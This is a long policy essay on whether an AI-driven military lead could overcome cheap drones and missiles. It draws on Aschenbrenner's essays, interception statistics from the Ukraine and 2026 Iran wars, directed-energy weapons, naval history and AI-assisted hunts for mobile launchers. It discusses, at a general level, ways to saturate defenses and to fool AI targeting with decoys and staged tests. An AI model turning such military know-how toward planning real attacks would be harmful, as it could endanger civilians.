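The best-known early statement of the decisive-lead argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It argues that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a state could run billions of automated researchers day and night. They would design weapons, and a century of military progress might take less than ten years. Robots would then take over factory work, including building more factories, and the economy could grow by tens of percent a year. The leading state would end up with better weapons and far more of them, including "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". Aschenbrenner imagines thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

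Economic growth at those rates could let the leading state defeat cheap weapons even if defense never becomes cheap. Suppose a lagging state launches 100,000 Shahed-type drones a year at $35,000 each, and the leader spends a hundred times that amount to stop each one. The defense costs $350 billion a year, or more than 1% of a $30 trillion economy. If that economy grows by 30% a year for ten years, the same defense costs less than 0.1% of it, and the leader can ignore the cost-exchange ratio even though it is still 100 to 1.

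The defense wouldn't have to be perfect either. Iran launched about 6,600 missiles and drones in the 2026 war. If defenders had stopped 99% of them, 66 would have got through. That many conventional warheads can wreck radars and kill people, but they are unlikely to stop a state determined to win, as 66 nuclear warheads might. If the decisive-lead argument holds for any weapons, it should hold first for cheap conventional ones.

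Aschenbrenner models such a war on the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American-led coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The war shows what a technological lead can do, but conditions favored the coalition. Iraq fought largely in desert, which offers much less concealment than cities or forests, and the coalition's aim was only to drive it out of Kuwait. In Afghanistan, the Taliban faced at least as wide a technological gap and outlasted the American-led forces.

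He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. In the much longer war of 2026, Iran destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars. This suggests that missile defense needs more improvement than his example implies, though it doesn't refute him, because nobody in that war had superintelligence.

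Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, accept much of this for conventional war. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They write that the only country with AGI could plausibly win a conventional war, perhaps against all other countries combined. They are less sure than Aschenbrenner that it could also disable nuclear arsenals. Warheads are simple devices with no network connection, submarines are hard to find, and governments would do more to protect both. If the arsenals did survive, a nuclear state that lost the AI race would lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

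This would leave states with only cheap weapons in a bad position. Some of the features that protect nuclear weapons also protect a sea mine, which is simple, hidden and connected to nothing. A drone fleet depends on workshops, imported electronics, operators and often radio links, and a leading state could target any of them. A few surviving drones would not deter an attack the way a few surviving warheads might. Goldstein and Salib also expect an AGI superpower to fight more proxy wars, in places where nobody would believe a nuclear threat. Countries in those places are the most likely to rely on drones.

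### How big a lead, and for how long

Aschenbrenner's century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speedup, the same as in Pruet and colleagues' undersea-sensing example. At that pace, a gap like the one in the Gulf War would require a lead of two to three years. A three-month lead would become a 20-year gap only if military research ran 80 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. A lagging state without enough chips would also be further behind than the age of its models suggests.

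The lead also has to last, and Aschenbrenner is pessimistic about that. He expects China to be able to steal the key algorithms, or the models themselves, unless American labs become much more secure. He also worries that North Korea or Iran could steal a superintelligent model and use it to invent new weapons of mass destruction. Those weapons would be a new equalizer, possibly a cheap one, developed with the same technology that was supposed to make the old ones obsolete.

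Even with perfect designs, someone has to build the weapons. Lockheed Martin has agreed with the Pentagon to increase production of Patriot interceptors from about 600 in 2025 to about 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, which means doubling output roughly every three years. At that pace, it would take about thirty years to reach a million a year. If robot factories could double output every three months, it would take less than three years. Much of the disagreement about decisive leads is about which of these rates is closer to the truth, and Aschenbrenner offers no evidence for a particular speed. He grants that frictions could slow things down, but thinks a decisive advantage would still arrive within years.

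The country with the best AI may not be able to build the most interceptors, because factories need explosives, rocket motors and electricity as well as designs. Aschenbrenner himself notes that over the previous decade China added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

The leader must also be willing to use its lead. A purely defensive buildup could protect its territory, but a weaker state could still threaten ships, distant bases and neighbors. To remove that threat, the leader would have to disarm or coerce countries that may not have attacked it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Aschenbrenner hopes that a leading United States would use its advantage to enforce safety rules and limit the spread of dangerous weapons, rather than for conquest. But Goldstein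 and Salib argue that a country that expected its rivals to get AGI soon would have a reason to attack while it was still the only one with it.

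## Whether defense can become as cheap as attack

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading state grows so rich that it can spend a hundred times as much on defense as its enemy spends on attack. A leading state without that growth needs defense to get cheaper. This has already happened with slow, propeller-driven drones, most of which Ukraine now shoots down for less than they cost Russia to build. It hasn't happened with ballistic missiles, and the fast jet-powered drones that Russia began launching in large numbers in mid-2026 are somewhere in between.

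### Working out the ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what each side spends when an interceptor (a missile or drone built to destroy an incoming one) does its job:

ratio = (shots needed per kill × price of one interceptor) ÷ price of the attacking weapon

The defender spends more than the attacker when the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is above 1. A crew that fires two $4 million Patriot missiles at a $35,000 Shahed spends $8 million, about 229 times the price of the drone. A crew using $3,000 interceptor drones that hit 60% of the time needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, interceptors per kill. Each kill therefore costs $5,000 on average, and against a $50,000 drone the ratio is 0.1.

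The prices are rough. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* gives estimates of $20,000 to $80,000 for a Shahed, which would put the cost ratio in the Patriot case between 100 to 1 and 400 to 1. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that Russia paid $200,000 for each drone it imported from Iran before it learned to build them for $35,000.

The 60% hit rate also looks too high. Ukrainian interceptor drones flew 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and brought down a little over 1,500 drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. That is about 4.2 sorties per kill, which would cost $12,600 if every $3,000 interceptor launched was lost. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, puts the cost at about $10,000 per Shahed in an interview quoted in razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective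 at Intercepting “Shaheds”*. Even at these costs, the defender spends only a fifth to a little over a third of what the attacker does.

American interceptors range in price from $5,000 to about $4 million, according to Stephen N R, in *Iran war's new defence lesson*. If a crew fires two at each $35,000 drone, the ratios come out like this:

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian, a small drone that rams its target | $5,000 | 0.3 |
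| Coyote | $126,500 | 7 |
| Lockheed Martin's planned cheaper missile | $2 million | 114 |
| PAC-3, a Patriot missile | $4 million | 229 |

Powerus, a Florida startup, based the Guardian on Ukrainian technology. The United States can therefore get cheap defenses by copying a poorer country, just as it got a cheap attack drone by copying Iran's Shahed.

### Value, stocks and production

A defender who spends 229 times as much as the attacker may still be making the right decision. A shot is worth firing if it costs less than the damage it would prevent on average. The E-3 radar plane that Iran hit in Saudi Arabia was worth $540 million. If a drone had a 50% chance of destroying it, two Patriot missiles that reliably stopped the drone would have cost $8 million and prevented an average of $270 million in damage.

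Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* applies this logic to Iran's October 2024 attack on Israel with 200 ballistic missiles. If a tenth had reached Israeli cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded in crowded streets, and hardly anyone would be asking what the interceptors cost.

Crews also can't always choose the cheapest weapon. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* looks at the US Navy's use of $2 million missiles against $2,000 Houthi drones in the Red Sea. A ship leaves port loaded for the worst threat it might meet, and only long-range missiles can protect the merchant ships around it. The destroyer USS Gravely once shot down an anti-ship missile with its close-in gun, which fires much cheaper ammunition, but the missile had come within a mile of a $2 billion ship and its crew.

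These are good arguments about a single engagement, but they weaken as a war goes on. Shooting down 10,000 Shaheds with two Patriots each would cost $80 billion. CSIS concedes that the United States can't "play catch" with every Houthi missile forever, and says that air defense gives it time to end the threat some other way.

*A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) raises a different objection to the rule that a missile defense is worth having only if adding to it costs less than adding to the attack. The rule assumes that the adversary knows the true cost-exchange ratio and is confident in it. That objection is fair for the Cold War, when neither side had fought a battle between missiles and missile defenses, but it matters less now that the price of a Patriot is public.

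In a short war, price may matter less than how many interceptors exist. American and Gulf crews fired 943 Patriots in the first 96 hours of the Iran war, according to FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours*. Replacing them would take 18 months at the production rate of 620 a year. The raw minerals in a $4.5 million Patriot cost only $5,000 to $15,000, but the United States has only one plant, in Utah, that makes the oxidizer for its solid rocket motors. Even if Congress doubled the budget, it would get few extra missiles for years.

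Russia launched nearly 7,500 long-range drones in May 2026, its record month. At February's rate of 4.2 interceptor sorties per kill, stopping them all would take more than 31,000 cheap interceptors. Factories affiliated with Powerus make about 3,000 a month, and their operators hope to reach 15,000 a month by mid-2027.

### What Ukraine's drones have destroyed

Ukraine has used cheap drones against Russian soldiers, ships and bombers, and Ukrainian claims often run ahead of what outsiders can confirm.

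On land, Ukraine uses about 10,000 small drones a day and Russia probably uses a similar number, according to the Hoover Institution essay. Zagorodnyuk's figure that drone units cause over 80% of Russian casualties comes from the Ukrainian side, and outsiders have no good way to check it. But they can see that both armies have responded to drones by putting metal cages on tanks, hanging nets over supply roads, and moving much of their work near the front underground.

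The essay's claim that Ukraine "has destroyed the Russian Black Sea Fleet" without a navy of its own goes too far. The fleet's best-known loss, the flagship Moskva, sank in April 2022 after two anti-ship missiles, not drones, hit it. Explosive drone boats did sink at least three more warships in early 2024, and Ukraine published video of the attacks. At about that time, it claimed to have disabled roughly a third of the fleet. Most of the surviving ships moved from Crimea to ports farther east, and merchant ships could sail from Odesa again. Ukraine needed to keep its ports open, so driving the fleet away helped it nearly as much as sinking it would have.

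In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near air bases. Ukraine's security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft worth $7 billion. A few days later, American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even on the lower estimate, the drones cost a tiny fraction of the value of the aircraft they destroyed, not counting a year and a half of planning and smuggling. Interceptors had little to do with the outcome, and shelters for the bombers or better guards outside the bases would probably have been a cheaper defense than any missile.

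### How Russia copied and improved

Russia quickly imitated Ukraine's small attack drones. For long-range attacks it started with an Iranian design, the Shahed. It received the first ones in August 2022, then agreed to pay $1.75 billion for the right to build them itself under the name Geran. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces what Russian engineers did with the drone afterwards.

Jamming was one of Ukraine's cheapest defenses. A jammer can throw many drones off course and uses up only electricity. In early 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that jamming neutralized nearly half the Geran drones in some night attacks. Russia responded with better satellite-navigation antennas. An antenna can cancel interference from one fewer source than it has elements, and Gerans went from four elements in 2023 to up to sixteen by 2025.

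Other changes began as improvised experiments. In November 2023 a Geran turned up with a phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, probably so that Russian operators could see where it stopped transmitting and route later drones around that spot. By mid-2025 nearly all Gerans carried a standard version. Later models relayed radio signals to each other, which let an operator in Russia watch live video and steer the drone.

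Russia expanded production at the same time. Its monthly drone launches rose from about 400 in 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. This counts against the idea that cheap weapons favor the weaker side, because Russia was the stronger side and ended up with the larger long-range drone campaign.

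### How Ukraine made defense cheap

Ukraine couldn't have met such numbers with Western missiles. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes the cheaper system Ukraine built from microphones, cameras and hobby-style drones. Acoustic sensors pick up the distinctive sound of a Geran's piston engine and track its direction, while radar, optical and infrared sensors provide more data. A crew launches an electric interceptor toward the drone, and onboard software guides the interceptor through the final approach, so the crew needs less skill.

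The sensors probably matter as much as the interceptors. A small battery-powered drone can't patrol for hours waiting for a target, so it is useful only if someone knows roughly where and when a Geran will pass. A network of microphones can provide that information cheaply.

Estimates of how many kills the interceptor drones account for differ widely. The Air Force put their share of destroyed Russian drones at 30% at the end of winter (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Around Kyiv, they shot down over 70% of Shaheds in February (Ukrinform, *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*). But Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defense minister, said in June that interceptors were bringing down about half of incoming Shaheds, up from about 10% over the winter (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones*).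 The Air Force measured a share of destroyed drones and Beskrestnov a share of incoming Shaheds, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the share clearly rose quickly and was highest around the capital.

Ukraine's defense minister said that interceptors shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March, a record, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026). Most of the drones in this widely quoted figure must have been smaller ones near the front, because Russia has never launched more than about 7,500 long-range drones in a month.

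In the spring of 2026, Ukraine was stopping up to about 95% of Russia's long-range drones. During the Iran war, American forces and Gulf states asked Ukraine for interceptors and for people who knew how to use them.

### Russia pays for speed

By then Russia was preparing faster drones. An ordinary Geran-2 flies at about 185 km/h, while the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 can reach 500 and 600 km/h respectively. Ukraine's interceptor drones have to chase their targets and ram them, and they had been designed for slow targets. At 600 km/h, a drone covers five kilometers in the thirty seconds a crew might need to identify it and launch.

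Ukraine recorded about 180 jet drones in all of 2025. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts around 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. In September there were 2,730, and Ukraine stopped about 55% of them. The share stopped rose to 66% in October, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine (*Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*), and to 77% in one week of late November, according to Vivdych (2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On December 6, Commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi put it at 80%.

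All these figures come from Ukrainian officials and don't always agree. Drapatyi also said that Ukraine stops 95 to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, but the official rate was 89% in October. Still, the trend is plausible. Ukraine took about three months to go from stopping roughly half to stopping four-fifths.

The improvement hasn't been cheap. F-16 fighters, whose air-to-air missiles are in short supply, account for 40% of the jet drones shot down, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). Destroying one jet drone costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026).

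The new drones also cost Russia several times as much as the old ones. If a jet drone costs $140,000, four times the price of a Geran-2, and a fighter shoots it down with one $500,000 missile, the cost ratio is 3.6, which is bad for Ukraine but far below 229.

Ukrainian engineers disagree about whether the ratio can get back below 1. One interceptor engineer told the Kyiv Independent that his team had prototypes fast enough to catch the jets and not much more expensive than existing models. But Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, argues in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that speed alone won't be enough, because guidance and tracking also hit technical limits against targets that fast. By late August, one jet-powered interceptor had entered service and four other designs were in field tests.

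Cheap defense did work in the sense that it pushed Russia to switch from its cheapest weapon to jet drones. Russian launches fell from nearly 7,500 in May to under 5,000 in July, partly because jet drones are harder to build. A poorer state might not have been able to switch at all. Russia gets the engines from China and plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to Zelensky, cited in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026).

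This has not made Ukrainian civilians safer. The United Nations counted 95% more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025. Those deaths have several causes, including a weapon against which Ukraine has no cheap defense.

### Ballistic missiles have no cheap answer

Ballistic missiles come down at several kilometers per second, far too fast for a small drone to catch. The United States relies mainly on Patriot and THAAD to intercept them. Patriot can also shoot at drones and aircraft, while THAAD is only for ballistic missiles.

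The United States has used about 65% of its prewar Patriot stock and has fewer than 1,000 missiles left, according to a CSIS analysis reported by Army Times. Its THAAD stock is down by about 38%, to between 234 and 278 interceptors. The THAAD estimates, which the Pentagon has not confirmed, are from July and differ from those CSIS gave in April. Together, the percentages and remaining stocks suggest that the United States fired up to about 1,850 Patriots and around 150 THAAD interceptors.

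The defenders probably fired only a minority of their Patriots at cheap drones, though commentators often describe the defense as millions of dollars wasted on them. In the first week, Iran fired over 500 ballistic missiles and nearly 2,000 drones (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). Two Patriots for each drone would have taken almost 4,000, more than the American stock before the war, so the defenders must have stopped most of the drones with something else. Two interceptors for each ballistic missile would have taken about 1,000, close to the number of Patriots they fired in the first four days, when Iran's attacks were heaviest. This estimate is crude, because THAAD, Israeli interceptors and others dealt with some of those missiles. But if it is roughly right, using $5,000 interceptor drones in place of Patriots wherever possible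 would save only a minority of the Patriots.

The cost-exchange ratio is a particularly poor guide to how hard it is to defend against ballistic missiles. CSIS found that American interceptors cost about twice as much on average as American attack missiles. If the enemy's missiles cost as much as American ones, firing two interceptors per kill would make the ratio 4 to 1. It would be higher against cheaper Iranian missiles, but probably still much lower than 229 to 1. Yet ballistic missiles are a harder problem than drones, because a defender who runs out of Patriots can switch to something cheaper against drones but has no substitute against missiles. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, says that the Navy's Standard Missiles could help, but that the ships carrying them are generally too far away.

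Ukraine has had too few interceptors to stop most of Russia's ballistic missiles. Zelensky said that it was getting only 12 Patriot missiles a month. Between September and late November 2026, it stopped 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. The launch total is an outside estimate, because the Ukrainian Air Force doesn't publish one. The same air force stopped 80% of the jet drones and nearly all the slow ones.

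The United States did much better, at least while its stocks lasted. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* reports that American and partner forces intercepted up to 90% of the missiles and drones aimed at American bases. The rest did $4 billion to $9.4 billion of damage, but CSIS found little evidence that they restricted American operations. Iran's launches also fell by 80 to 90% after the first days, so the defenders never had to keep firing at the opening rate.

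A second war soon afterwards would be more dangerous. If the United States had to go back to firing two Patriots at every drone, 500 Shaheds, which cost $17.5 million in total, would empty its remaining stock. The Army has awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for more Patriots through 2032, but Mark Cancian, one of the CSIS analysts, says a missile paid for today takes three to five years to arrive.

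For a lagging state, this makes ballistic missiles look like a better equalizer than drones. But missiles are much harder to build, and far fewer states can make hundreds of them.

### Lasers, microwaves and guns

Some newer defenses don't fire missiles at all, which could bring the cost of a shot close to zero.

A laser holds a beam on one spot of a drone until the heat burns through the skin, ruins the sensors or ignites the fuel. Israel's military received its first operational Iron Beam laser at the end of 2025, and the US Navy has one called HELIOS on the destroyer USS Preble. Modern War Institute expects each shot from these lasers to cost under ten dollars, excluding the cost of the laser itself. Fog, dust and cloud weaken the beam, and the laser needs a clear line of sight.

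A laser also deals with one target at a time. Suppose it reaches five kilometers and takes seven seconds to destroy a drone and turn to the next. A Geran-2 takes about 97 seconds to cross that distance, so the laser could stop 13 of them. A jet drone at 500 km/h takes 36 seconds, so the laser could stop five. An attacker who sent 20 jet drones at once would get most of them past it.

High-power microwave weapons are better suited to groups of drones. They send out a burst of radio energy that creates currents in a drone's electronics and makes them fail, and the beam is wide enough to hit many drones at once. In an August 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus disabled 49 small drones with a single pulse. The US Army has a few Epirus prototypes. The main limit is range, because a drone twice as far away receives only a quarter of the energy. Metal shielding would partly protect a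 drone, and the pulse can also damage friendly electronics.

Guns are the oldest of these ideas and the furthest along. A camera or radar follows the drone, software predicts where it will be when the bullets arrive, and a motor aims the barrel. The German-made Skynex, which Ukraine uses, fires 35 mm shells that burst into a cloud of metal in front of the target. Ukraine has also developed a smaller automatic turret called Sky Sentinel. In August, an Air Force spokesman told the Kyiv Independent that automated systems had begun to appear among its mobile gun teams. AI helps because human gunners are bad at hitting small, fast targets at night. But a machine gun reaches only about two kilometers. Covering Kyiv would take nearly 70 of them, even with no overlap, and drones could still overwhelm any one of them.

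None of the directed-energy weapons has had much effect on a large war yet. The Ukrainian armed forces credited aircraft, missiles, mobile gun teams, drone crews and jamming with bringing down October's drones, and didn't mention lasers or microwaves. For now, directed-energy weapons make most sense around a few valuable sites, such as a radar or a power plant, and a state would need a great many to protect a whole country.

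### The torpedo boat and the destroyer

Navies had a similar argument in the late 19th century. The self-propelled torpedo, which Robert Whitehead developed in the 1860s, let a small, cheap boat sink a battleship. French naval thinkers known as the Jeune École ("young school") argued that swarms of these boats could offset Britain's much larger fleet. One of them, Admiral Théophile Aube, became navy minister in 1886 and delayed work on battleships.

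Britain fitted its battleships with searchlights, nets and quick-firing guns to defend them against torpedo boats. In the late 1880s the Royal Navy also built special gunboats to hunt torpedo boats, but they were too slow to catch them. In 1893 it tried again with HMS Havock, a "torpedo boat destroyer" that was fast enough and had heavier guns. Destroyers soon carried torpedoes and took over the torpedo boat's job as well, and Britain could afford far more of them than France could.

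Britain's response to the torpedo is probably the best historical support for the view that the stronger side catches up, but it took nearly two decades, and torpedoes remained a threat. Before World War I, Britain gave up its plan to blockade enemy ports at close range because torpedoes and mines had made those waters too dangerous. Submarines then carried torpedoes beyond the destroyer's reach and came close to cutting off Britain's supplies in 1917, until convoys reduced the losses. France never got its cheap way to defeat the Royal Navy, but weaker navies gained a lasting ability to keep battleships away from their coasts.

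The contest between Gerans and interceptors looks similar so far to the one between torpedo boats and the ships built to stop them, except that each stage takes months instead of years. Ukraine's first interceptors, like the slow gunboats, were good enough until their targets got faster. It is still unclear whether jet-powered interceptors will succeed as the destroyer did.

### What would settle it

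The most useful number would be the full cost per kill against hundreds of drones that attack at once and need no radio or satellite signal. Today's figures come from easier conditions. Suppose jamming stops half the drones in a raid at almost no cost. If the attacker switches to drones that jamming can't stop, interceptors have to stop twice as many, so spending on interceptors doubles even if the price of each stays the same.

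Cost per kill also has to be measured as the attack grows, because the average can stay low even when the defense runs out of interceptors. Suppose a power plant has 200 interceptors at $3,000 each and needs 4.2 per kill, as Ukraine did in February. It can stop 47 drones at about $12,600 each, which is enough against an attack of 40. In an attack of 400, the cost per kill would be the same, but 353 drones would get through.

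Better guidance would help more than a lower price. If the same 200 interceptors hit five times out of six, they could stop 166 drones instead of 47. A leading state's AI should be most useful here, both in the interceptors and in the network that assigns them to targets. The attacker can also use AI to spread out its drones, time their arrival and hide the real ones among decoys.

A convincing test would therefore send a mixed force of a few hundred slow drones, jets and decoys at a defended site within an hour, and count everything the defender spent, including sensors and crews. If the defender shot down nearly all of them at a cost per kill below the price of the drones, a lagging state could no longer count on drones to hurt a leading one. Ukraine's air defense has more experience against drones than any other, yet it failed to shoot down 255 jets in that one week of late November.

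## Whether a leading state could destroy the weapons first, including nuclear ones

A leading state that can't shoot down missiles and drones cheaply might try to destroy them before launch, which planners call a counterforce strike. American forces tried this on a large scale against Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991 and, with a lot of help from AI, against Iran's in 2026. The second attempt went much better, yet Iran still kept roughly half to 70% of its missiles. That result may be good enough in a conventional war, but it would be a disaster against a nuclear arsenal, because one surviving missile can destroy a city.

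### From detection to a confirmed kill

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, hit it, and confirm that it is gone. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

AI helps most with detection and identification, because armed forces collect far more images than people can look at. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the main American targeting system, built by the software company Palantir. The system's computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone footage, and a person checks them. In 2024, the version used in the Middle East combined 179 sources of data. Combining sources also helps with tracking,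 because one sensor can pick up a vehicle that another has lost.

Maven ranks the aircraft and missiles available for a strike by distance, fuel and time to target. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven can go through damage reports after the strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

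The time saved matters a great deal against anything that moves. In 1991, at least 50 minutes passed between British commandos spotting a target and bombs landing on it. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could by then be anywhere in an area of about 3,500 square kilometers. If the delay were five minutes, the area would be 35 square kilometers. (Roads make both areas smaller in practice.)

### Cheap ways to survive

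Doubling a mobile launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since it was last seen, and a faster truck doesn't require advanced AI. Crews can also move at night or under cloud, hang nets over roads, and park in tunnels or under bridges. If they spread the launchers out, finding one reveals little about where the others are.

When launchers are rare and trucks are common, even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms, and decoys add to them. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and 100,000 trucks, and the attacker's software recognizes 99% of launchers but mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher. It will flag about 20 launchers and 100 trucks, so five out of six alarms will be false. If the country adds 80 decoys good enough to fool the software, nine out of ten alarms will be false.

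A defender that knows its rivals are watching can also stage misleading missile tests, so that they train their AI models on bad data. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, has argued that AI could help plan such deceptions and so offset some of the advantage it gives to surveillance.

Hiding a weapon makes it harder to use, as in the contest between hiders and finders that Calcara and colleagues describe. A launcher deep in a tunnel is hard to destroy but can't fire from there, and a crew that stays off the radio may not receive its orders.

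### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

In January 1991, Iraq began firing modified Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The missiles were inaccurate, but the American-led coalition feared that Israel would retaliate and that Arab members would then leave the coalition. *Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 2,493 sorties against Scud targets.

The coalition's hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers went badly from the first night, when it bombed fixed launch sites that turned out to be decoys. According to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a 2001 RAND study by William Rosenau, Iraq had already dispersed its mobile launchers, hidden them in culverts and under highway bridges, and disguised some support vehicles as civilian buses. Iraqi crews could set up and fire a Scud in under 30 minutes, compared with up to 90 for Soviet crews.

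Pilots sighted what they took to be mobile Scud launchers 42 times but could aim well enough to drop weapons only eight times. They still reported hitting about 100 launchers, nearly three times as many as American intelligence thought Iraq had. The Department of Defense later acknowledged that most, and possibly all, of these were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds. The Air Force's postwar survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any launchers. After the war, UN inspectors found 62 complete missiles and up to 19 launchers.

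Iraq's missile fire fell from 4.7 launches a day in the first week to 1.5 a day afterwards. Some officers credited the commandos in western Iraq. But Rosenau points out that the rate was about the same for missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, from an area the commandos never reached, and that launches increased again in the last week. The visible hunt still achieved its political aim by helping persuade Israel to stay out of the war.

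### The hunt for Iran's launchers

In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States had drones that could watch an area for hours, much better sensors, and the Maven AI targeting system. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Most of the campaign's more than 13,000 targets can't have been missile launchers, since Iran had only about 500 launchers when the war began.

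It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that people made every final decision. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how well Maven had performed, and nobody has published a comparison with what the same staff could have done without it.

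Speed also didn't correct bad data. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Officials blamed human error rather than new technology. Defense One (2026) argues that, more generally, software can generate targets faster than people can check them. Bad data could presumably also lead a military to leave a launcher off its target list.

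The campaign did suppress Iran's attacks, which were down by about 90% in late March. But American intelligence could then confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, and thought another third was probably damaged or buried (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*).

Estimates of the surviving launchers differed even more. The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) reports that the Israeli military counted about 160 working launchers in mid-March. By early April, Israel estimated that 20 to 25% still worked, while American intelligence estimated that about 50% were intact. According to Israel Hayom (2026), the estimates differed because Israel had written off launchers trapped in bombed tunnels, while the United States still counted them.

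Iran recovered many of the trapped launchers. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes classified assessments from early May. According to these, Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles, and had regained access to about 90% of its underground sites. One reason so much survived was a shortage of bombs that can penetrate deep bunkers, a problem that better software would not have fixed. The Pentagon wanted to keep some of these bombs for a possible war with North Korea or China, so it often sealed tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside.

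FDD, a Washington think tank that favors more strikes, objects in *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) that the 70% figure combines ballistic and cruise missiles. It thinks Iran lost a third to a half of its ballistic missiles and about half of its launchers. It also stresses Cooper's claim that the strikes damaged or destroyed over 85% of Iran's arms industry, which would make the losses hard to replace.

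More recent reports support parts of both accounts. In November, American intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) puts this at about half the prewar arsenal. Israel National News' *Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly* (2026) cites a Western estimate that Iran can build 50 ballistic missiles a month. At that rate, Iran would need 20 months to replace 1,000 missiles, so the damage to its factories was serious but not crippling.

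The bombing destroyed fewer missiles than the fall in Iran's stockpile suggests, because Iran fired many of the missing ones. FDD counts 2,200 to 2,400 launched in four rounds of fighting between 2024 and 2026, and Foreign Affairs counts about as many in the 2026 war alone.

Modern targeting worked much better at stopping launches than at destroying launchers. Crews don't fire while they are hiding or digging out a tunnel, and in a conventional war, stopping launches may be enough for the attacker. But the attacker has to keep up the pressure, and striking some targets means leaving others alone. About half of Iran's drone capability and most of its coastal cruise missiles survived, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2, partly because the air campaign had not focused on the coast.

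### Why a 95% chance isn't enough

Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 nuclear launchers, far better than anyone managed in Iran. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and on average one launcher survives. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 20, the attacker would need about a 99.7% chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 5 | All of 20 | All of 100 |
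|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

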